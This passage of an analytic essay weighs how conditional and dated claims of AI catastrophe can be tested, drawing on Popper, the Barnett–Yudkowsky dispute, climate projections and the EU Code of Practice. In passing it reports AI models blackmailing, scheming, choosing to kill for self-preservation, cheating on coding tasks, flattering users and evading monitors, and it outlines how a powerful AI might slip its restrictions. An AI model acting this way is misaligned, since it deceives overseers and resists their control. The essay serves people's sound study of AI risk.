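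AI Frontiers had argued that the virology test was a reasonable proxy for useful ability, and that this ability would help attackers as well as researchers. The trial is evidence against this in the case of beginners, since o3 had the score but the beginners who could use it did not get the expected benefit. Developers now describe the test more cautiously. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its model among the best on the test's text-only questions, where human experts score 21.1%, but says the test measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

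Later evidence is consistent with the same divide between work on a screen and work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology questions and other computer-based tasks, including questions from the virology test. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. In many cases, they came close to the experts' scores or beat them. The exception was a set of virology questions that needed long answers, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it 58%, a gap too small to be meaningful. So beginners can get much of the AI's knowledge out of it when the task ends with an answer on a screen. The study didn't test whether they could turn that knowledge into a working experiment.

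None of this shows that 0.3% is the right number. The experts in 2025 may have been thinking of people with some training and laboratory experience who could judge the AI's advice, and the trial excluded such people. Its participants also had only eight weeks, and the models it used are now more than a year old. No repeat of the trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Forecasters who knew the first result predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one, so they didn't expect AI to reach the level that would double their estimate of the risk before the end of the decade. The people surveyed in 2025 had been at least as sure that they had time, but their forecast for the test was too late by five years or more. Parry's respondents, by contrast, greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory.

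## The charge that conditional claims cannot be refuted

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and he also thought that most scientific predictions are conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his contrast between predictions of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place" and "unconditional scientific prophecies", of the form "Y will take place". A physicist can predict that a kettle will boil if someone heats it enough, without predicting that anyone will do so. To predict unconditionally that the kettle will boil, the physicist needs a further fact, such as that it is on a lit stove.

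Popper argued against Marxists and others who claimed to foresee the course of history. He thought astronomers could predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive. It also changes with what people learn, and he thought no society could scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

This seems to favour the capability-conditional claim over the dated forecast, which depends on the timing of future discoveries. But the danger from AGI also depends on future knowledge, namely how much people will have learned about making AI safe, so leaving out the date removes only one of the two unknowns.

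Conditional form alone doesn't make a claim scientific, either. People trust the prediction about the kettle because they have boiled many kettles. "If AI becomes superintelligent, everyone will die" has the same grammar, but nobody has ever seen its condition hold. By Popper's standard, such a claim is scientific only if people can tell when the condition holds and whether the outcome has followed.

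Few of these claims can be refuted outright, because most are probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, neither a catastrophe nor its absence proves the forecaster wrong. A fair test of such a claim is one that could substantially lower a reasonable person's confidence in it.

### How a claim escapes testing

An "if-then" claim is wrong only if the condition holds and the outcome doesn't follow, so nobody can show that it's wrong if the condition never holds. That could happen because people heeded the warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. If they did so permanently, nobody would find out what a superintelligence would have done. Someone who wants to stop AI therefore needs indirect evidence, just as an engineer can justify the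 closing of a bridge that might have stood for years by showing afterwards that its steel was cracked.

An author can also avoid refutation by raising the capability level each time a model reaches it. Outsiders can counter this by keeping a list of the author's warnings. In the earlier example of a warning tied to ARC-AGI-3, one warning that came to nothing lowered an observer's confidence in the author's reasoning from 50% to 34%. Five in a row would lower it to about 3%, if the results were independent.

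Many warnings contain a proviso such as "without adequate safeguards". Unless the author specifies in advance what would be adequate, no result can count against the claim, because a defender can call the safeguards inadequate if a catastrophe follows and adequate if none does. The experts in the biorisk survey avoided this problem by forecasting the effect of a specific package of safeguards. MIRI is also specific, holding that "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown will stop "misaligned smarter-than-human AI systems" from destroying humanity. However, the word "misaligned" could create the same problem as "adequate". If a superhuman AI left people alone, a defender could say that it had been aligned after all. Yudkowsky and Soares largely rule this out in their book by saying that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it.

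A proviso can be legitimate. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's physics implied. Two astronomers, Adams and Leverrier, kept the physics, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. Another astronomer, Galle, looked there and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, before they blamed Newton. According to Lakatos, a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions shields every major theory in this way.

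Adams and Leverrier explained Uranus's unexpected orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and their excuse was a good one because they predicted where astronomers could find it. Someone who says that a particular safeguard has prevented disaster can likewise predict what a model would do without it, and testers can check by removing the safeguard in a sealed environment. If someone says only that the safeguards must have been good enough, testers have no specific prediction to check.

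Extinction also leaves nobody to score the forecast, and that affects the incentives of everyone who makes one. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the risk is p and reports r pays a penalty of r² if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, nobody collects any penalty, so the expected penalty is:

(1 − p) × r²

This is lowest when r is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. A rule that normally rewards honesty would therefore reward everyone for reporting no risk. Forecasting a smaller disaster avoids the problem. For example, the fourth of Carlsmith's six premises is that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage, and people would survive a disaster of that size to record it.

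Nobody would be alive to confirm a claim that superintelligence is certain to cause extinction, but people could easily see that they had survived. A single case of survival would refute the claim if it had included a definition of superintelligence and a time limit.

### A theory that predicts only the end

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in their book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. In their summary, the book's argument is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

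Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that also makes predictions about weaker systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about superintelligence. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, yet have maintained that each new finding was compatible with their views all along.

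The argument is older than the systems it now covers. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, traces the basic story mostly to online writing from 2005 to 2008 and says it makes up roughly the first two-thirds of the book. The argument may have survived the change in technology because it rests on facts that hold for any kind of AI, or because it was always too vague for any discovery to affect it.

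Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from current models. In an online appendix, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, they list six examples:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, xAI's chatbot, made wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
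- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say one would expect this if AIs had "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful, but not if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is human, since Hitler was a person, and that it is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not antisemitic.

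The two sides compare the examples with different alternatives. In the table, an observer starts out thinking three theories are equally likely. The chances of seeing such examples under each theory are invented.

| Theory | Before the examples | Chance of such examples | After the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs have alien drives | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| AIs have human-like drives | 33% | 60% | 46% |
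| It is easy to make AIs nice | 33% | 10% | 8% |

On these numbers, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the examples are strong evidence against the view that niceness is easy, but the examples can't distinguish alien drives from human ones. If the chance of seeing this behaviour under alien drives were only 30%, because it looks so human, the final probability would be 30% for alien drives and 60% for human-like drives.

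It is unclear how reassuring human-like drives would be. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because one superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, and argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. Their argument depends on which humans the AIs resemble. An AI that had learned blackmail from human writing would be human-like, but few people would want it to be superintelligent.

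The critique is also in tension with itself. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. They also say the six examples support the opposite conclusion. If evidence from current models counts against the theory, then the theory makes predictions about current models and can be falsified. A narrower complaint remains, that the theory's authors accept evidence for it and explain away evidence against it.

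### Discounting good behaviour

This narrower complaint has some merit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developer trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anyone's motives in the same way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they say, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

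The comparison with colleagues is weak, because people have long experience of colleagues and share their biology. They know much less about how an AI comes to have motives, and they know that a company selected for the AI's friendly behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to treat good behaviour as only weak evidence of good motives. But if bad behaviour also counts as evidence, there is a limit to how weak the evidence from good behaviour can be.

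Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 30% chance of doing something alarming in tests if the theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. An observer who gives the theory a 50% chance of being right should raise that to 75% after an alarming result. After a clean result, the observer should lower it to 44%, since a clean result had a 70% chance if the theory is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong. One clean result matters much less than one alarming result, as Yudkowsky and Soares would say. But clean results from five models in a row would lower the observer's estimate to 22%, provided the results were independent.

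More alarming results have come out since the essay appeared, including the Hugging Face break-in and the reported behaviour that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither case involved a plan to kill anyone, and neither shows whether the underlying drives are alien. But they count against Barnett and colleagues' confidence that developers can keep AI safe by fixing each problem as it appears.

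### Whether weaker systems are a guide to stronger ones

People disagree about testing largely because they disagree about AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after AI becomes able to kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only beforehand, but the ideas have to work afterwards, on the first try. If the two periods are very different, engineers will learn little about strong systems by testing weak ones.

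Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They place Microsoft between an agent with no power and one that could take over the world, because it would be hard to switch off but couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI to pass through similar stages, during which people will notice problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. Their main evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

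Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a comparison to people trying to enslave unfriendly dragons, which will turn on their owners once mature, whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can know how a dragon's growth affects its safety, because dragons don't exist. This objection is fair, but the worry can be stated without the comparison. An AI that would turn on people only when it could win might behave well at every earlier stage. A slow rise in ability would then allow more tests, but none of them would show whether the AI was safe.

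The two sides also disagree about the theory's main analogy. Evolution selected humans for having surviving descendants, but people came to want other things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar result from gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Barnett and colleagues point out that gradient descent adjusts all of those numbers directly, whereas evolution can alter only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. They think learning in the brain is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so this comparison suggests that people mostly get what they train for.

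Critics can examine a theory without waiting for the disaster it predicts. If the analogy with evolution fails, the theory loses much of its support, whatever happens later. Defenders can also examine how well the analogy with human learning holds, given that people raised in the same culture still cheat and blackmail.

One reply in the forum discussion defends this kind of reasoning. The commenter wrote that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical because there are good reasons to think the dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, a superhuman AI might work it out too, even though current models can't. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a test, people dismiss it as a toy example.

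That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it shows only that deception is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to extinction into stages, including harm that spreads widely, people failing to stop it, and people failing to recover. Each stage needs its own argument, and evidence for one "does not automatically support the entire pathway". The book's title implies near certainty, which requires a strong argument at every stage.

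Yudkowsky's distinction between easy and hard calls suggests another defence, that someone may know the outcome without knowing the path to it. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. However, this confidence comes from the program's record against other players. The amateur can also make an intermediate prediction without knowing any particular move, such as expecting to be in a worse position by move 30. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say roughly where it will be next month. Someone with a sound theory of why superintelligence will be lethal should usually be able to make a comparable prediction about the systems that come just before it.

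### Theories that agree until the end

Some defenders reply that the charge applies equally to their opponents. Suppose two people expect superintelligence at the same time and expect the same events until then, but one thinks it will kill everyone and the other thinks it will be harmless. Nothing that happens before it arrives can favour either view. The defenders add that their warnings did include predictions that could be tested against the view that AGI was impossible or centuries away, and that people who held that view have been losing the argument.

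Critics can answer that a theory is usually called unfalsifiable if no observation could contradict it, regardless of what other theories there are. By that definition the two views may differ. No number of years without a catastrophe can contradict "a catastrophe will happen some day", but one catastrophe would contradict "no catastrophe will ever happen" (though after an extinction nobody would be there to notice). The two views are equally open to refutation if both name a deadline, as in "everyone will be dead within ten years of the first superintelligence" and "not everyone will be".

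But the defenders are right about the probabilities. If two theories give the same chance to everything that happens before superintelligence, observing those events doesn't change the odds between them. Confidence in either theory must then come from elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues rely partly on the record of other technologies, which people made safer by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on arguments about what training does to motives. Someone who puts the conditional risk at 0.1% needs such support as much as someone who puts it at 99%.

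The two views also seem likely to differ before the end. The table lists some questions they might answer differently. Neither side has endorsed these answers, but they follow fairly naturally from what each believes.

| Question about weaker systems | If patching problems works | If drives are alien |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fix for one model still work on its successors? | Usually | Less often as models improve |
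| Do new kinds of misbehaviour appear as models gain abilities? | Fewer over time | Regularly |
| Does the misbehaviour resemble what people do? | Mostly | Less as training relies less on human writing |

Zvi's point that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded some monitors better than GPT-6 Astra had bears on the first question and slightly favours the pessimists. But an optimist could expect developers to respond by building better monitors. Each side would have to say beforehand how many such failures it expected.

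The warning could be true even if the two sides could never agree on a test. A claim and its denial are equally hard to test, so if that difficulty counted against the claim, it would count against the denial too. It is a reason not to be very confident in either one, unless there are strong arguments to replace the missing tests.

### Why a good model may be hard to build

When scientists can't safely cause an event, they often study it by building a simplified model. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would need to include to inform the debate about extinction. They take no position on whether the risk is real. They start from the view that people shouldn't test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident it is false, and that even indirect experiments usually require building powerful AI.

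The paper examines a hypothesis it calls the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The weak version is that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme ...". The argument for it has four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly. Second, an AI with an imperfect goal will have reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. Third, humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them. Fourth, restrictions on a sufficiently powerful AI will fail, because it can act through people, build copies or tools, disable the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

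Kovarik and colleagues compare the task with judging whether a rocket will miss the Moon. If someone argues that it will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't help, however accurate it is otherwise. Each step of the extinction argument sets a similar requirement:

- The model can't treat things like "harm" as basic parts of its world. A game in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" says nothing about how hard it is to specify what people value.
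- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in the model's world.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. Crashing the boat in a racing game isn't enough.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way around its restrictions. For example, there might be other agents who respond to it, or the restrictions might be physical objects that it can damage.

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. For a rigorous proof, it has to be simple enough for an excellent team of experts to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is close to the best. Some versions of poker are that simple, but they contain nothing like extinction. The real world meets every other requirement but is far too complicated. Each of those other requirements makes a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to current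 scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

Kovarik and colleagues raise this as a possibility but don't prove it. They don't rule out a solvable model that meets the requirements, and they note that people might split the problem into parts that simpler models could handle. A model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Their hypothesis is also very weak, because it concerns unlimited optimization and doesn't specify how much would be enough to cause extinction. Someone could accept it and still think no real AI will ever come close to that amount. A warning about actual systems would need the stronger, quantitative version, which they mention but don't attempt.

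Barnett and colleagues ask for evidence but get mainly theory. Kovarik and colleagues explain why good evidence may be scarce, but their explanation also makes the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares hard to justify. If the best available models leave out essential parts of the problem, informal arguments that no one has managed to model can't support much confidence either.

### Scoring the relation after the input was wrong

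Climate science offers a way to score a conditional relation even when its input forecast was wrong. A projection of future warming combines a guess about emissions with a model of how the climate responds to them. If the guess is wrong, the projected temperature can be wrong even though the climate model is right.

Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two. They first compared the warming in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with observed temperatures, and found that ten were consistent. They then compared the warming per unit of "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. With the difference between projected and actual forcing accounted for in this way, 14 were consistent with observations.

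A small invented example shows what the correction does. Forcing is in watts per square metre and warming in degrees Celsius.

| | Change in forcing | Warming | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| What happened | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Model A predicted too much warming because its forcing estimate was too high, but its relation between forcing and warming was exactly right. Model B predicted the right temperature because its errors in the forcing and the relation cancelled out. Anyone who checked only the temperatures would have trusted the wrong model. A dated forecast of an AI catastrophe can go wrong in the same ways.

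The method could work for harms that happen often. Suppose a forecaster expects AI's time horizon to double three times by 2029, with each doubling adding $10 billion to annual cybercrime losses, for a total of $30 billion. If the horizon instead doubles five times and losses rise by $50 billion, the dated forecast was $20 billion too low, but the predicted relation between capability and harm was right. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress allow a rougher version of this check.

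Climate scientists have advantages that AI forecasters lack. They can measure forcing on an agreed scale, and the temperature changes every year, so they have many observations to compare with a model. AI ability has no such scale, as METR's three time horizons for one model showed. Losses from cybercrime depend not only on AI ability but also on how many people are online and how many report a theft. And if a catastrophe either happens once or doesn't happen, forecasters can't measure how harm changes with capability.

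The correction could also become another excuse, since a forecaster who can adjust for anything after the fact can rescue any forecast. Correcting for forcing was legitimate because the old projections had used it as an input from the start. An AI forecaster should likewise name the inputs in advance and accept an error in anything else as an error in the claim.

### A checklist applied to two claims

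An author who wants to give others a fair chance to refute a conditional claim should fix the capability level in advance, define the outcome, say how long after AI reaches that level the outcome should happen, and make predictions about weaker systems. The level should include any conditions about safeguards or training methods. The table applies these requirements to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and to the LEAP panel's median forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

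| Requirement | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | LEAP forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Level fixed in advance | Partly: "it" means superintelligence | Mostly: AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 |
| Outcome defined | Yes: everyone dies | Yes: a catastrophe related to AI kills over a tenth of the world's people within five years |
| Time window | None | By 2050 |
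| Predictions about weaker systems | Few, and mostly explanations of past cases | Some, such as cybercrime losses, but not tied to the 5% |

It is hard to tell whether the condition in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has been met. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the dangerous period as one in which an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, and nobody can safely test for that. If a very capable AI appeared and people survived, a defender could say that it hadn't yet been powerful enough. A defender could also say that the AI was waiting, since the claim has no time window, or that the method had changed, since the book's thesis is about methods like today's.

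A more exact version of the claim would rule out all of these defences. One such version is "If a company has AI that does all its research better than its best human researchers could, trained by gradient descent on data like today's, and the AI stays in use, everyone will be dead within ten years." Yudkowsky and Soares might reject this wording, perhaps because they would set the capability level higher or expect the AI to wait longer, but they could then supply their own level and number of years.

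The LEAP forecast does better on the checklist, but it would still be much harder to refute than the exact version of the title. The table shows how an observer's confidence should change if AI reaches the stated level and the time window passes without the predicted catastrophe. The observer starts with equal confidence in the stated risk and in a rival estimate of 1%.

| Stated risk | Chance of no catastrophe if the claim is right | Confidence in the claim afterwards |
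|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 5% | 95% | 49% |

Popper valued theories that rule out a great deal, and by this measure the boldest claim is the easiest to refute once its author has defined it properly. The claim that everyone will die rules out survival. The LEAP median rules out very little, because it is already a forecast that there will probably be no catastrophe. It is also a median of many people's estimates, so critics have no single theory to challenge, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have at least published the argument behind their title.

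Predictions about weaker systems would therefore help test both claims, for different reasons. They would allow Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to be tested before the only decisive test, which they think nobody would survive. They could also provide evidence about the LEAP experts' forecast, which the final outcome will barely test. For instance, the experts might say how often they expect AI agents to break out of a test environment in 2027 if the risk by 2050 is 5%, and how often if it is closer to 50%.

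## Decisions that still need a date

A finance minister who accepts that AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe still doesn't know whether to pay for protection in this year's budget. The same figure could justify an emergency programme if AGI is two years away and a modest research grant if it is 50 years away, so she also needs a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which the conditional claim doesn't include.

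If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the risk from AGI that arrives in that time is 5% (50% × 10%). If it has a 10% chance, the risk is 1%. Now suppose a five-year programme would halve the conditional risk while it runs, and the minister will pay $10 billion for each percentage point of risk it removes. On the first forecast the programme removes 2.5 points and is worth $25 billion. On the second it removes half a point and is worth $5 billion. If it costs $15 billion, she should start now in the first case and wait in the second, though her conditional risk is the same in both. (The figures in these examples are invented.)

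The date can also change which safeguard she should choose. Suppose she can build only one. A quick safeguard takes a year to build and halves the conditional risk, while a thorough one takes three years and cuts it by nine-tenths. Suppose also that AGI is certain to arrive within a given period and is equally likely to arrive in any year of that period.

| | Total risk if AGI comes within 4 years | Total risk if AGI comes within 20 years |
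|---|---|---|
| Quick safeguard | 6.25% | 5.25% |
| Thorough safeguard | 7.75% | 2.35% |

With the four-year period, AGI has a 75% chance of arriving before the thorough safeguard is ready, so the quick safeguard is better. With the 20-year period, that chance falls to 15%, and the thorough safeguard is much better.

### Counting back from the arrival date

The next table shows the chance, under each of the first two forecasts, that AGI arrives during the three years it takes to build a safeguard. It assumes the chance of arrival is spread evenly over the five years.

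| Work starts | Safeguard ready | If AGI has a 50% chance within five years | If AGI has a 10% chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | In 3 years | 30% | 6% |
| In 1 year | In 4 years | 40% | 8% |
| In 2 years | In 5 years | 50% | 10% |

To find the latest acceptable start, the minister has to decide how large a chance of being late she will accept:

latest start = date when the chance of arrival reaches her limit − time needed to build

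If her limit is 10%, she can wait two years under the slower forecast. Under the faster one, the chance of arrival reaches 10% after one year, so work should have started two years ago. If she planned for the median date instead, she would start in two years and have an even chance of being late.

Some preparations, such as extra unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that move with the worker, take years of legislation and administration. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can wait for signs of job losses before they help displaced workers, but a government that waited until then to start this work would leave people unprotected when they most needed help.

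### Planning for the 10% date

*AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes treating the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as the deadline for solving alignment, because waiting for the median date gambles with everyone's life. It borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing within 10 to 15 years, humanity would do far more to prepare than it is doing for AI. A 2026 update on the forum, *AI Risk timelines*, put the 10% date in that same year and made it the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

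Readers objected to the estimates behind these dates. The 2022 post claimed a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and cited Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% within 14 years. One reader replied that Karnofsky's estimate was a different claim and not a consensus. The post's author answered that it implied perhaps a 6% or 7% chance within ten years, and that the difference wouldn't change what anyone should do.

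In 2026 the dispute was wider. The post relied on forecasts from Metaculus and two betting sites. A commenter pointed out that, for one of the Metaculus questions, a system could count as "weak AGI" by only passing a Turing test, solving some language puzzles, doing well on school mathematics and learning an old video game. A developer could train one network for those tasks without making it dangerous. The author replied that a single system able to do them all would be general enough to do much else, including AI research. The commenter suggested forecasting automated AI research directly, which seems better if that is the capability people fear. Another commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at far below one in 10,000. People who agree to use the 10% date still have to decide whose forecast to take it from.

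It is also unclear why the limit should be 10%. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year, r the conditional risk, L the loss from a catastrophe and c the cost of having a safeguard ready a year sooner. If the safeguard removes all the risk, having it ready for that year is worth the cost when:

h × r × L > c

Suppose AGI would bring a 10% risk of a catastrophe that causes $1 trillion in losses, and running a safeguard for an extra year costs $1 billion. The extra year is worth buying if AGI has more than a 1% chance of arriving in it. If the loss would be $100 billion, that chance has to exceed 10%. The safeguard should therefore start earlier if the catastrophe would be worse, and later if the safeguard is more expensive.

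For human extinction, L is so large that the inequality supports almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues see this as a weakness of the argument, since anyone can defend one more safety measure by pointing to a remote disaster. They list the harms of preparing too early, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody starts. Those harms are easy to overlook because no one can count inventions that were never made. But a government that trains experts and builds testing laboratories because it expects AGI in 2030 will still have a use for them if AGI comes in 2050.

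If the 10% date falls before any safeguard could be ready, it shows that preparation is late but not what to do about it. *AI Risk timelines* calls for a pause, which would push back the arrival date rather than speed up the safeguards.

The 2022 post's author also recognized that a date isn't enough, and proposed in a comment asking experts for both the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving and the chance of doom if it arrives that year. Answers of "2030" and "40%" would imply a 4% risk of doom from AGI arriving by 2030, if the danger were the same for any earlier arrival.

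### Ord's case for a broad range of dates

Toby Ord argues against planning for any single date. He thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and he notes that many experts' own forecasts are very wide. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. But he gave it a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. By his forecast, a planner who prepared only for arrival in the next term, the most likely of these periods, would probably be wrong.

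Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from three to 100 years ahead. He warns ministers against picking whichever plausible date suits them and against waiting for experts to agree, since they may not agree until the AI arrives.

He wants governments to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come sooner, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who sees a 50% chance, it keeps half, and a project that has its effect sooner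 may be better.

One reader whose forecast was about that short replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader argued that AI is more dangerous if it comes soon, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that most of this work would still be useful if AI came late. Ord partly agrees. Fewer people work on safety now than probably will later, so an extra person can achieve more today, and he thinks this sometimes outweighs the chance of finishing too late. He also expects some plans to lose value with time, since by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may want much stricter rules.

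Another reader complained that the point where AI could take over the world is as hard to define as AGI. Ord answered that a precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, would lead forecasters to spend their effort on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for legal reasons. Forecasters would then need a second forecast to connect the milestone to the danger.

Ord's advice and the 10% date suit different decisions. A safeguard that must be in place before AGI arrives needs a deadline. A foundation making 50 grants can spread them across many possible arrival dates, and if it judged every grant by the 10% date, it would never fund slow projects.

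### An official rule that asks for both

The European Union asks AI companies for both capability levels and dates. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can manage the most serious risks under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission calls the Code voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies may show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

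Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code defines "systemic risk tiers" for each of the main risks. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", though the company may add other metrics, and at least one tier must be above what the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Under a separate measure, the company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, so following the Code produces both parts of a dated forecast. However, the harm estimate may be as rough as the word "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a probability of arrival.

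The date in Measure 1.1 is for the company's own models, but a government needs to know when any company will reach the next tier. Suppose five companies each estimate a 10% chance of reaching it within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, that chance could be as low as 10%.

The Code lets companies use joint forecasts, and its signatories have discussed how to make them. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that their taskforce considered combining companies' estimates into an industry view at its third meeting. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 the taskforce discussed how data on the use of released models can help companies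 assess risk. The Code also requires companies, after releasing a model, to make their best efforts to gather information for their time estimates. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying law, including by recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Measure 1.1 doesn't require a company to compare its date with the time needed to build the safeguards. Measure 4.2 partly fills this gap by requiring a company to act before going further if its risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon" unacceptable. To leave enough time for a safeguard that takes three years to build, "soon" would have to include risks three years away.

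### Whether a safety margin can replace the date

A company could try to manage without arrival forecasts by setting its trigger well below the dangerous level, testing its models often, and starting to build the safeguard when a model reaches the trigger. Barnett and Thiergart find this idea, sometimes called a "safety buffer", in the policies of several AI companies. Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin, which has to allow for models that improve after a test, tests that miss abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

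How large the margin must be depends on the speed of progress. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test, so the company loses the whole interval between tests before it starts building. If ability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, then:

doublings needed = (time between tests + time to build) / doubling time

Suppose the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. The company tests every six months and the safeguard takes three years, which makes 42 months in all.

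| Task length doubles every | Doublings in 42 months | Trigger must be set at |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.5 | 3.5 hours |
| 6 months | 7 | 19 minutes |
| 3.6 months | 11.7 | 44 seconds |

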